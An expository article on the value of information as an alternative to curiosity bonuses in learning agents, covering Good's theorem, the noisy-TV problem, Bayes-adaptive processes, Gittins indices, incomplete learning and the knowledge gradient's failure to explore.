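# Value of information for the task as a bounded alternative to open-ended curiosity

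## What information is worth, and what it means for curiosity to be satisfied

In the study of learning agents, exploration means acting partly to gain information. An agent that starts out ignorant of its surroundings has to do some exploring, and designers have two broad ways to encourage it. The first, open-ended curiosity, gives the agent extra reward for novel, surprising or instructive experience, whether or not the experience helps with any task. The second keeps the task's reward as the only reward, so the agent looks for information only when it expects the information to increase that reward. Decision theorists call this expected increase the value of information.

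The second design is attractive because an agent that explores only for the sake of a task should stop exploring once it knows enough to do the task well, without being told to. Whether it does stop depends on the task and on the agent's initial beliefs, and it may lose something by stopping.

### Agents, returns and beliefs

An agent is a program that repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation from its environment. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, call the record of actions and observations so far the history. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a period called the horizon. For tasks with no end, researchers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and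 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its undiscounted value.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. Its prior is the probability it assigns to each possible environment before it observes anything, and its posterior is those probabilities after it updates them on its observations using Bayes' rule. Regret is the reward the agent loses, compared with always taking the best action, because it has to learn which action is best.

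Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a quantity whose possible values have probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The mutual information between an observation and an unknown quantity, also called information gain, is how much the observation lowers the entropy of that quantity on average.

The simplest setting is the bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or "arms", whose average rewards it does not know. Two rules for choosing an arm will recur. An upper-confidence-bound rule adds a margin to each arm's estimated reward, with a larger margin for a more uncertain estimate, and picks the arm with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws one possible environment at random from the posterior and takes the best action for that environment, so it chooses each action with the probability the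 agent assigns to that action being best. Neither rule calculates what an observation is worth. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classes the ideas behind both rules as reward-based exploration, in contrast to methods that ignore the task's reward when choosing where to explore.

### The value of an observation

Suppose an agent has to choose once between a sure option that gives a reward of 50 and a risky one that gives 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The risky option has an expected reward of 40, so the agent takes the sure option.

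If the agent learns the outcome of the gamble before it chooses, it collects 100 with probability 0.4 and takes the 50 with probability 0.6. Its expected return is then 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. Perfect information raises the expected return by 20, so the agent should pay at most 20 for it.

A test that is right 80% of the time, whichever way the gamble will turn out, is worth less. The result is favourable with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and a favourable result raises the chance that the gamble pays to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%. The agent then gambles, with an expected return of 72.7. An unfavourable result lowers the chance to about 14%, and the agent takes the sure 50. The average return over both results is 60, so the test is worth 10. The threshold in this problem is 60% accuracy. A test that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result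 leaves the chance of a payout near 45% and the agent still takes the sure 50. News of how a coin landed in another room is also worth nothing, because it cannot change the agent's choice either.

| What the agent learns before choosing | Bits learned about the world | Expected return | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| How an unrelated fair coin landed | 1.00 | 50 | 0 |
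| Result of a test that is right 55% of the time | 0.007 | 50 | 0 |
| Result of a test that is right 80% of the time | 0.27 | 60 | 10 |
| How the gamble will turn out | 0.97 | 70 | 20 |

In his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory", Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis at Stanford, distinguished the amount of information from its worth. He pointed out that if ruin on the stock market and whale steak for supper are equally probable, Shannon's theory of communication assigns the same amount of information to either event. A decision-maker also has to know the consequences of each. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity, and he defined the value of the offer as the expected profit with the revelation minus the expected profit without it. No real experiment can reveal more about the quantity than the clairvoyant would, so this value is the most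 that any experiment on it can be worth. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) had anticipated the idea in their treatment of sampling in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted Howard's paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

Howard's example is a firm bidding for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Without further information, the firm does best to bid 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost in advance would add 1/96 to that, and knowing the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid has only twice the range of the cost, or one extra bit of uncertainty, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much because it lets the firm decide whether it will win. Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate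 gains, so values of information can't simply be added together.

### Why free information never has negative value

In none of these examples did information have negative value. This holds generally for a single decision, and I. J. Good gave the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains the proof and traces its ancestry through Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had found a similar proof before his death in 1930, in a note published only decades later as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

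The argument compares two ways of choosing. For each act and each possible result of an experiment, take the part of the act's expected utility that comes from the cases in which that result occurs. In the gamble with the 80% test these parts are:

- favourable result: 32 for the risky option, 22 for the sure one
- unfavourable result: 8 for the risky option, 28 for the sure one

An agent that chooses without looking has to take the same act in both cases, so it adds up each option's parts and picks the larger total, 50 rather than 40. An agent that looks first can pick the larger part in each case, and gets 32 + 28 = 60. The sum of the largest parts is never smaller than the largest sum, because an agent that has looked can still do what it would have done without looking. The two are equal only if one act is best whatever the experiment's result.

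This claim is about the expected payoff before the result is known. In 12 cases out of 100, the test wrongly favours the gamble and the agent gets nothing, when it would have had 50 without the test. The claim also requires that the information is free, or that its cost is subtracted from the total; that looking does not change what the options pay; and that the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then acts on them. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, who give an event a range of probabilities instead of a single number, at least under the plausible theories of how such agents should decide. The proof also takes the agent's prior as given, and if that prior is badly wrong, the value the agent computes for an observation may be too.

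Once information has a price, the agent has a stopping point. Suppose the 80% test costs 8 and the agent can repeat it as often as it likes, with independent errors each time. The first test is worth 10, so the agent buys it. After an unfavourable result, even perfect information would be worth only 7.1, less than the price of another test. After a favourable result, a second test is worth 3.6 on its own, and the option to buy more tests afterwards does not raise that value to 8. Either way, the agent stops after one test because it has reached satiation, the point at which further information is worth no more to it than it costs. It is still uncertain when it stops, since after a favourable result it gives the gamble a 27% chance of failing.

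### Curiosity bonuses and the unpredictable screen

People sometimes pay for information they cannot use. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) had volunteers play a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing with equal chances. While they waited for the outcome, they could watch one of two rows of cards turn over, only one of which revealed the outcome. Nothing they learned could change their winnings. They clearly preferred the informative row when it was free, and they sometimes chose it when it cost 1, 3 or 5 cents out of any winnings. Averaged over all prices, the 40 participants in the first experiment chose it on 44% of trials and gave up about 3% of the money on offer. A model in which people dislike prolonged uncertainty fitted 37 of the 40 better than one in which they value information only for its use.

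Designers of learning agents build in something similar on purpose. They add a curiosity bonus to the task's own reward, and three versions are common. A prediction-error bonus is larger the worse the agent's model predicted the latest observation. A count-based bonus is larger for situations the agent has visited less often. An information-gain bonus rewards a reduction in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about how the environment works. These bonuses are useful because, as Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) note in *BAMDP Shaping*, commonly used learning algorithms don't account for the value of information, and the bonus serves as a rough substitute for it.

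A curiosity bonus can reward behavior other than what it was meant to encourage, and the standard example is the noisy television. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a bonus for prediction error. At first almost everything surprises it, so it moves around. As its model of the corridors improves, their bonus fades and it moves on to new ones. Then it finds a screen that flips between channels at random. No amount of learning will make the next channel predictable, so the prediction error stays high and the bonus continues. If the bonus outweighs what the agent expects to earn elsewhere, it maximizes its total reward by staying to watch. A count-based bonus has the same problem wherever each new picture counts as a new situation. Rewarding accurate prediction instead also fails, because the agent may settle in front of a blank wall, where prediction is easy.

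Lidayan and colleagues explain precisely what has gone wrong. They define the value of the information in an agent's history as the difference between the best return the agent can expect from its current situation given that history and the best it could expect given only its initial beliefs. They use the Bayes-adaptive formulation, which treats what the agent knows as part of its situation. An hour in front of the television adds a lot to the history, but that information has zero value if none of it helps the agent earn more.

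An information-gain bonus handles pure noise better. Once the agent is sure that the screen is random, more watching teaches it nothing further about how the environment works, so the bonus stops. The total bonus is also limited, because on average the agent cannot gain more bits than its initial entropy contained. But this limit depends only on how much there is to know, regardless of its usefulness. Such an agent would still seek information about the unrelated coin in the table above, and in a large world it could go on learning irrelevant regularities long after it knew enough for its task. Some designs therefore reward only information about which action is best.

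A designer can also cap a curiosity bonus without tying it to the task. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus will not corrupt the final policy, beyond an error that shrinks towards zero, if it rewards only increases in a quantity that can never fall and has an upper limit. They tested this with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. One agent earned its bonus from the number of different levers it had tried. It tried more levers than an agent without a bonus, the bonus ran out, and it settled on the rewarding lever. Another agent earned a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, which has no such limit over time, and it kept leaving the rewarding lever to collect the bonus. For the television, they suggest a bonus for the best accuracy the agent's model has yet reached on a fixed set of examples, which cannot keep rising while the agent watches noise. The lever-counting bonus,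 however, is the same for every untried lever, even one that the agent already has good reason to think worthless.

### What "bounded" can mean

When someone calls an agent's curiosity bounded, they may have any of three claims in mind.

For a single decision, the total value of information has a ceiling by construction. In the 50/100 problem the ceiling is 20, and the combined value of the agent's tests cannot exceed that, however many it runs. The 80% test is worth 10, and the ceiling that remains after it averages 10 over its two possible results, which adds up to the original 20. The ceiling is in the units of the task, so it grows with the stakes. If the payoffs were a million times larger, perfect information would be worth 20 million.

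Another is that the value of further information falls to zero as the agent learns, which a ceiling alone does not guarantee. If the agent has no useful test available, the ceiling may stay at 20 indefinitely. The ceiling can also rise again after falling. In the example, it is 7.1 after one unfavourable test, but a favourable second test would return the agent to its original uncertainty and the ceiling to 20. And if the agent faces a new gamble every day, with a new outcome to discover, each day has its own ceiling of 20 and the value never runs out. The total then depends on the horizon and the discount factor.

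The last claim is that the agent is limited in the means it uses to get information. Neither a ceiling on the information's value nor a decline in that value makes this true. The calculation uses probabilities and payoffs, and it accounts for how the agent gets an observation only as a cost, if someone has included that cost in the return. Suppose the agent could buy the 80% test for 8 or bribe an official for 5 to tell it how the gamble will turn out. The test leaves it 2 better off and the bribe 15, so it bribes the official and then stops because it has nothing left to learn. Howard saw the same thing in his bidding problem, where the valuable secret was the competitor's. He remarked that one might say "facetiously" that he had demonstrated the payoff in industrial espionage.

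## The Bayes-optimal agent, which explores only when it expects to gain

In the 50/100 gamble, the agent could finish learning before it had to act, but most tasks don't allow this. A robot finds out where a corridor leads by driving down it, which takes time and may earn or lose reward. An agent in this position needs a single number that combines the reward from an action with the value of what it learns by taking it. A standard construction provides this number.

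### Making beliefs part of the state

Researchers usually model a task with many steps as a Markov decision process. The environment is always in one of a set of states. The agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. An agent that knows all the rewards and probabilities can compute the best action for every state. A learning agent can't do this directly, because it doesn't know which process it is in.

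The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process gets around the difficulty by enlarging the state. Lidayan and colleagues, whose analysis of curiosity bonuses rests on this construction, trace it to Bellman and Kalaba in 1959 and Martin in 1967. It has four parts:

- The agent starts with a prior over the processes it might be in.
- Each enlarged state is a pair made up of the physical state s and the history h of everything the agent has done and observed. The history determines the posterior, so the pair records both where the agent is and what it believes.
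- The reward for an action is its average over the possible processes, weighted by the posterior.
- The probability of each next physical state is also a posterior average, and the history grows by whatever the agent has just done and seen.

Nothing in the enlarged process is unknown. The agent's ignorance of its environment has become chance about what it will see next, and it can calculate those chances. The value of an action then has two terms:

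value of an action = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state with the longer history

Everything the agent learns from an action enters through the longer history. An observation increases the second term only if it lets the agent choose better later, and no separate term rewards information for its own sake. A policy for the enlarged process specifies an action for every possible history, so it is a complete learning algorithm, as Duff pointed out in 2002. The best such policy is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it earns the highest expected return under the agent's prior, including the effects of future learning.

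*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) uses almost the same construction but adds an information-gain bonus, and proves that the bonus shrinks to zero as the agent becomes sufficiently certain of the environment's dynamics and rewards. A Bayes-optimal agent without the bonus can stop exploring sooner, if nothing it might find would be worth the search.

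Lidayan and colleagues split the value of an enlarged state into two components. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect from its physical position if it had learned nothing since the start. The rest is the value of the information in its history. Writing V for the best expected return and h₀ for the empty history at the start, the split is

V(s, h) = V(s, h₀) + [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)]

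This is true by definition, so it doesn't provide a method for exploring, but it is useful for diagnosing what a situation offers. A position close to a known goal has a high value of opportunity, and the edge of an icy cliff has a low one. An agent that has searched one wing of a maze and found nothing has still gained value of information, because it can now confine its search to the rest.

### The caterpillar and the bush

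Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step forever. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, so a nearby bush is probably empty, but with probability 0.1 it gives 150 per step. Walking between the two plants takes one step and subtracts 5 from the reward. The caterpillar learns whether the bush has food the first time it tries to eat there.

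Take a discount factor of 0.95. A caterpillar that stays on the weed earns 21 / (1 − 0.95) = 420. For a caterpillar that goes to look, there are two cases to work out from the moment it arrives:

- If the bush has food, the caterpillar stays there and earns 150 / 0.05 = 3,000.
- If the bush is empty, it loses a step finding out and pays 5 to walk back, and then it eats at the weed for ever. This comes to −5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420, or about 374.

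The average value on arrival is 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374 = 637. Discounting this by one step and subtracting 5 for the outward walk gives 600. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar therefore goes to look, although nine times out of ten it will end up with about 351 instead of the 420 it could have had by not going.

If the caterpillar knew in advance what was in the bush, it would walk there only when there was food, and its expected return would be 662.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 242.5 to a caterpillar that would otherwise stay on the weed, but only 62.5 to one that can go and look for itself, because the second caterpillar already expects to gain the other 180 by looking.

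Under the definition above, a particular history can have a negative value of information. The caterpillar expected 600 when it hatched, but once it is back on the weed after a wasted trip, it expects 420, so its history has a value of −180. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which is about averages, and the caterpillar would do no better by forgetting the bad news.

An agent with the right prior and correct arithmetic may still never explore. Lidayan and colleagues describe a "certainty-equivalent" agent, which at each step picks the best fixed plan under its current beliefs, as if those beliefs would never change. This agent expects the bush to yield an average of 15 per step. Going to the bush and staying there is worth 280, alternating between the plants is worth −100, and eating at the weed is worth 420, so the agent stays at the weed. More patience would not change this, because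 the weed yields 21 per step. The agent ignores the option of walking back after a disappointing first bite, and the whole advantage of exploring comes from that option. Lidayan and colleagues argue that many standard learning algorithms make the same omission, including Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly.

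Whether the Bayes-optimal caterpillar looks depends on its discount factor. The same equations give these returns:

| Discount factor | Stay on the weed | Go and look | Gain from looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 | 13.6 | −28.4 |
| 0.8 | 105 | 100.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.9 | 210 | 264.1 | 54.1 |
| 0.95 | 420 | 600.0 | 180.0 |

The break-even discount factor is about 0.815. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules in Clinical Trials*, interpret one minus the discount factor as the probability that the experiment ends at any given step. A caterpillar that expects to live for fewer than about five and a half steps should therefore not look in the bush. It will never learn what was there, even though its choice is optimal by its own standards. The prior also matters. At a discount factor of 0.95, looking is worthwhile only if the caterpillar gives the bush at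 least a 2.8% chance of having food, so a prior that is wrong by a few percentage points can prevent all exploration.

### The price of information in a bandit

In a bandit problem, only the agent's beliefs about the arms change from one step to the next. Even so, researchers struggled to analyze the problem for decades. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as sabotage. Gittins and Jones solved the discounted version in 1974.

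Their solution gives each arm a number, now called the Gittins index, which depends only on that arm. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, summarise the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. They introduce it with a problem the economist Martin Weitzman called Pandora's box. An agent has several closed boxes, pays to open any of them, and then keeps the contents of one. Suppose it has already opened a box containing 10, and two others cost 1 each to open. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing.

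The index of a closed box is the amount in hand at which the expected gain from opening the box equals its cost. For box 1 this is 12, because half of (14 − 12) equals the cost of 1. For box 2 it is 13. The optimal policy opens the box with the highest index and stops when the best prize so far exceeds every remaining index. Here the agent opens box 2 first and opens box 1 only if box 2 is empty, for an expected return of 11.4. An agent that considered only one opening at a time would start with box 1, which offers the larger immediate improvement over 10, and its expected return would be 11.3.

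A bandit arm's index is the guaranteed payment per round that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that payment for ever and playing the arm with the option to give it up later. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes it as the highest price worth paying for the chance of further play. The index also equals the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that the agent can get from the arm by choosing when to stop. Streeter (2019), in *Bayes Optimal Early Stopping Policies for Black-Box Optimization*, uses this form to decide when a computer should abandon an unpromising run. Always playing the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal if the arms are independent, the horizon is infinite and the agent discounts by a constant factor.

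Katehakis and Derman calculated the index for medical treatments that either succeed or fail. Before the first trial, their agent considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. They tabulated total discounted returns, and multiplying those by one minus the discount factor gives the price per round:

| Evidence about the treatment | Expected success rate | Index at γ = 0.5 | Index at γ = 0.75 | Index at γ = 0.9 |
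|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.559 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| One success | 0.667 | 0.706 | 0.747 | 0.800 |
| One failure | 0.333 | 0.376 | 0.426 | 0.500 |
| Nine successes and nine failures | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The gap between the index and the expected success rate is how much immediate expected reward the agent will give up for information. An impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.5 will choose an untried treatment over a sure option worth up to 0.56 per round. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the limit rises to 0.70 because it has longer to benefit from a good discovery. The gap shrinks for both agents as evidence accumulates. After 99 successes and 99 failures, the more patient agent's gap has fallen from 0.203 to 0.004.

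The same pattern holds for arms with normally distributed rewards. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* proves that the index never falls when the agent's prior uncertainty about an arm rises. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows that as the agent becomes more patient and its discount factor γ approaches 1, the index approaches the γ-quantile of the posterior for the arm's average reward. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 therefore values an arm at roughly the 99th percentile of that posterior. It behaves much like an agent that follows an upper-confidence-bound rule, but it does so because it has calculated what information is worth.

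### Settling on the worse arm

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can choose between an untried treatment and a familiar one known to succeed 60% of the time. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) states the optimal rule, which is to experiment while the index exceeds the sure payoff and otherwise to avoid the unknown option. The untried treatment has an index of 0.703, which is above 0.6, so the agent tries it. If the first patient does not recover, the index falls to 0.500 and the agent goes back to the familiar treatment.

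The agent never tries the new treatment again. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) gives the reason, which applies to any rule that depends only on the agent's posterior. Using the familiar treatment teaches the agent nothing about the new one, so its beliefs don't change and it makes the same choice in every later round. Yet after a single failure there is still a 16% chance that the new treatment is better. When the new treatment really is better, the agent drops it after one patient a fifth of the time on average. Some other runs of bad luck also make the agent drop it, so the total chance of losing the better treatment is higher.

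Economists call this incomplete learning, and it can happen even when no arm is familiar. Rothschild (1974) showed that a shop choosing optimally between two prices, with demand unknown at both, may settle permanently on the less profitable one, so two identical shops could end up charging different prices. Banks and Sundaram (1992) studied bandits with any finite or countable number of arms and found that an optimal agent has a positive probability of staying forever with whichever arm it is currently using. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the result to a general class of discounted bandits.

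Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a wider family of discounted problems than bandits and proved that, under general conditions, the agent's beliefs always converge. They do not always converge to the truth, but in some of these problems complete learning is optimal.

How much an agent loses in this way depends on whether later rounds are discounted. If the rejected treatment in fact cures 90% of patients, a hospital that follows the agent's policy loses 0.3 cures per patient indefinitely, which most people would call a serious failure. The agent's discounted return, however, gives almost no weight to the distant future. A modified agent that retries the rejected treatment every hundredth round for ever is certain to discover the true rate eventually, and the retries reduce its discounted return by less than 0.00002, out of a total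 of about 6. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved a general result: however small the margin, some policy within that margin of the optimum learns whatever the data can reveal, while other nearly optimal policies behave very differently in the long run. Discounted return is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will ever find the best option, and a designer who cares about that has to make it a separate requirement.

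Greater patience makes this kind of error rarer. Jacko reports a 1981 result by Kelly that, under a technical condition on the priors, the Gittins rule for arms that succeed or fail becomes simple as the discount factor approaches 1. The agent plays the arm with the fewest failures so far and breaks ties in favour of the arm with the most successes. As long as every arm sometimes fails, the agent keeps returning to all of them, so it is certain to identify the best one.

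It also never stops exploring. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the agent must play the better arm about four times as often as the worse one to keep their failures equal, so it uses the worse arm on about a fifth of its rounds for ever and averages 0.84. Jacko evaluated a version of the rule on experiments of 120 to 2,400 patients and concluded that it explores too much. Kelly described three stages for any fixed discount factor below 1. The agent starts with the fewest-failures rule, gradually moves away from it, and finally plays a single arm for good. A more patient agent stays in the first stage longer, but it stays there for ever only in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

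An agent cannot both stop exploring and be certain of identifying the better of two noisy arms. As Jacko notes, certainty requires playing each arm infinitely often, so a designer who wants exploration to end must give up that certainty, whatever stopping rule the agent uses.

### Why exact calculation is out of reach

The Gittins index breaks one large problem into many small ones, but only under strict conditions. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) notes that all the proofs need both an infinite horizon and constant discounting. In one of its examples with a fixed horizon, the index strategy switches to the second arm once that arm's expected reward exceeds about 0.082, whereas the optimal threshold is about 0.116. The loss from this seems small, since the two strategies behaved almost identically in experiments with two arms and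 short horizons.

Other departures from the setting in which the index is optimal matter more. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* describes a bandit with 100 related arms, the first of which never gives the best reward but lets the agent learn about the others faster. An agent using an index that values each arm only for its own rewards would never select it. The caterpillar's problem also falls outside the setting, because the net reward from eating at a plant depends on where the caterpillar is. Scully and Terenin quote the statistician Tor Lattimore's description of the setting as the "miraculous case".

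Outside that setting, the agent has to solve the enlarged process itself by working backwards from every possible history. For two treatments and a fixed number of patients, this is more practical than many researchers believe. In 1964 a Univac computer solved the problem for 25 patients. Jacko's software finds the best choice in every possible situation for up to 1,440 patients on an ordinary machine with about 32 GB of memory, and it can find the best first choice for up to 4,440.

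The difficulty is that the number of possible situations grows very fast. An agent with two treatments and 100 patients can face about 4.6 million combinations of successes and failures. With ten treatments instead of two, the number is about 3 × 10²². Outside bandits, the order of events can matter too. An agent with four actions and ten possible observations after each one has more than 10³² possible histories after twenty steps.

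Nobody can compute a Bayes-optimal policy for a problem of that size, so a practical agent needs to estimate the value of an observation with less computation. One of the simplest estimates ignores all learning after the next observation.

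## The knowledge gradient, which looks one observation ahead and can stop too early

Researchers call this estimate the knowledge gradient. An agent that uses it treats the next round as its last chance to learn, and assumes it will then stick with whichever option looks best after that round.

For a bandit, let μ(a) be the posterior mean reward of arm a, and let V be the highest of these means. Pulling an arm changes the agent's beliefs and so may change V. The knowledge gradient of an arm is the average rise in V from pulling it once, and the agent picks the arm with the highest score:

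KG(a) = (average V after one pull of a) − V

score(a) = μ(a) + H × KG(a)

The multiplier H is the number of rounds left after the current one. If the task never ends and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ, H is γ / (1 − γ), or 9 when γ is 0.9. The value of 10 for the 80% test in the 50/100 gamble was the knowledge gradient for an agent with one decision left. By Good's argument, KG(a) cannot be negative, and it is zero when no result of a single pull would change which arm the agent prefers.

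The score rewards the information an action provides, not uncertainty itself. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* describes a bandit in which the second arm always pays 1 and the agent sees what the first arm would have paid in every round, whether or not it pulls it. An agent that follows an upper-confidence-bound rule may pull the first arm even when its estimate is below 1, because the estimate is uncertain. Under the knowledge gradient, both arms get the same information bonus, because the agent learns the same thing from either choice. The bonuses cancel, so the agent goes by its estimate, which is correct here.

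### From laboratory measurements to bandits

The rule comes from ranking and selection, a problem in which an experimenter divides a fixed number of measurements among several alternatives, then chooses one and is judged only on that choice. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016) credits Gupta and Miescke with the original idea. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik developed the theory in 2008 for alternatives whose values have normally distributed priors.

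Powell describes the results in an annotated list of his group's papers, *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*. The rule is optimal by construction when one measurement remains, and the experimenter's final choice becomes the best one as the budget grows without limit. The method suits measurements that take a lot of time or money. Frazier, Powell and Simao used it to tune two parameters of a simulation in about six runs, each of which took more than a day.

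The normal distribution matters for the guarantee because a normally distributed measurement can be arbitrarily large, so there is always some chance that one more measurement will put a trailing alternative in front. The knowledge gradient of an uncertain alternative is therefore always above zero, though it may be very small. The experimenter also loses nothing by measuring, since unused measurements in the budget have no value.

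In a bandit, each exploratory pull may reduce the total reward. Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier adapted the rule to this setting in *The Knowledge Gradient Algorithm for a General Class of Online Learning Problems* (2012), for normally distributed rewards and for priors under which one arm's reward gives information about another's. In their experiments, the adapted rule performed about as well as the best approximation to the Gittins index then available. The guarantee for ranking and selection does not carry over to bandits in general.

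"Bayesian Q-Learning" (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) had already brought a related measure into reinforcement learning. Its agent keeps a probability distribution over the long-run return of each action in each state. For each action, it calculates the expected gain from learning that action's return exactly, which is called the myopic value of perfect information. Learning the return helps only if it changes the agent's choice, either because the current favourite's return turns out lower than the runner-up's expected return or because another action's return turns out higher than the favourite's expected return. The agent adds this value to the action's expected return and picks the action with the highest total. Because a single try usually reveals much less than the exact return, the measure is an upper limit on what the try can be worth to the agent's next choice, whereas the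 knowledge gradient calculates the value of one actual observation.

### An arm the agent never tries

Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give a small problem in which the knowledge gradient fails completely. The agent knows that the first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The second arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 if it is good and 1/4 if it is bad. The agent's prior probability that the second arm is good is p.

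The second arm has an expected reward of 1/4 + p/2. If the agent pulls it once and gets a reward, the probability that it is good rises to 3p / (1 + 2p). The agent then prefers the second arm only if this probability exceeds 1/2, which requires p > 1/4. For any p up to 1/4, no single result can change the agent's choice, so the knowledge gradient of the second arm is zero and stays zero when multiplied by a longer horizon. The agent therefore stays with the first arm, which gives no information about the second. The second arm is good with probability p and would then give an extra 1/4 per round, so the agent's expected loss is p/4 per round for as long as the task lasts.

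Here the agent's loss grows without limit by its own standard. The Bayes-optimal agent in the medical example also abandoned an arm that might have been better, but it lost little by its own discounted standard.

When p = 0.2, the second arm's expected reward is 0.35. One success raises it only to 0.464, but a second raises it to 0.596, which is enough for the agent to switch. If the agent commits to two pulls before deciding, it loses an expected 0.15 per pull compared with the first arm, or 0.30 in all. Both pulls succeed with probability 0.1625, and the agent then gains 0.096 in each later round. The average gain is 1/64 per later round, so the agent recovers the loss after about 20 rounds. If the agent stops testing when the first pull fails, the expected loss falls to 0.1625, which it recovers after 11 rounds.

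Perfect information about the second arm would be worth p/4, or 0.05 per round. A rule based on the myopic value of perfect information would therefore give a reason to try the arm, although it would value the first pull as if it provided perfect information.

Looking only one step ahead explains only part of the difficulty. Any deterministic rule that selects an arm from the posterior alone, ignoring how many rounds remain, can leave the agent on a known arm for good. Russo and Van Roy point out that a rule that never selects the known arm is no better, because the agent then keeps pulling the second arm even when it is bad. Every deterministic rule of this kind therefore has a prior under which its loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed horizon avoids this because it takes the horizon into account, and the value of p at which it gives up falls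 towards zero as the horizon grows. The knowledge-gradient agent also takes the horizon into account, but it does so by multiplying the horizon by the value of one more observation, which is zero when p is below 1/4.

### When the second observation is worth more than the first

In this example, the first pull has no value alone, but the two pulls together do, so the knowledge gradient can stop too early. It would be a sound stopping rule if each extra observation always added less value than the one before, because an agent could then safely stop at the first observation not worth making. The table continues the calculation for p = 0.2 and larger fixed tests.

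| Pulls of the second arm before deciding | Average gain per later round | Later rounds needed to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | never repaid |
| 2 | 0.0156 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.0180 | 26 |
| 4 | 0.0268 | 23 |
| 6 | 0.0340 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.0485 | 62 |

The gain can't exceed 0.05, the value of perfect information. Returns eventually diminish, but not at the start, when the agent has to decide whether to begin.

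Economists call this the Radner–Stiglitz nonconcavity, after a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. When one option is clearly ahead, a small amount of information has no value, because information becomes valuable only once there is enough of it to change the decision. Similarly, the tests in the 50/100 gamble had no value up to 60% accuracy, and each percentage point above that added 0.5.

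Radner and Stiglitz assumed a finite number of possible worlds and possible signals, which excludes most models of how people buy information. In *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2002), Chade and Schlee give conditions that produce the same effect in a general setting. Bikhchandani and Mamer note in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss* (2013) that plausible general results about the value of information are false, so establishing diminishing returns requires restricting the kind of decision.

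Whether returns to information diminish also depends on how the amount of information is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that one natural measure makes returns diminish everywhere, while another almost never does. In the 50/100 gamble, a clairvoyant who answers with probability q and otherwise stays silent is worth 20q, so the value rises from the start. But an agent can't usually get information in that form. It gets whatever one pull or one measurement provides, and for a noisy measurement the value can stay flat for a long stretch before it rises.

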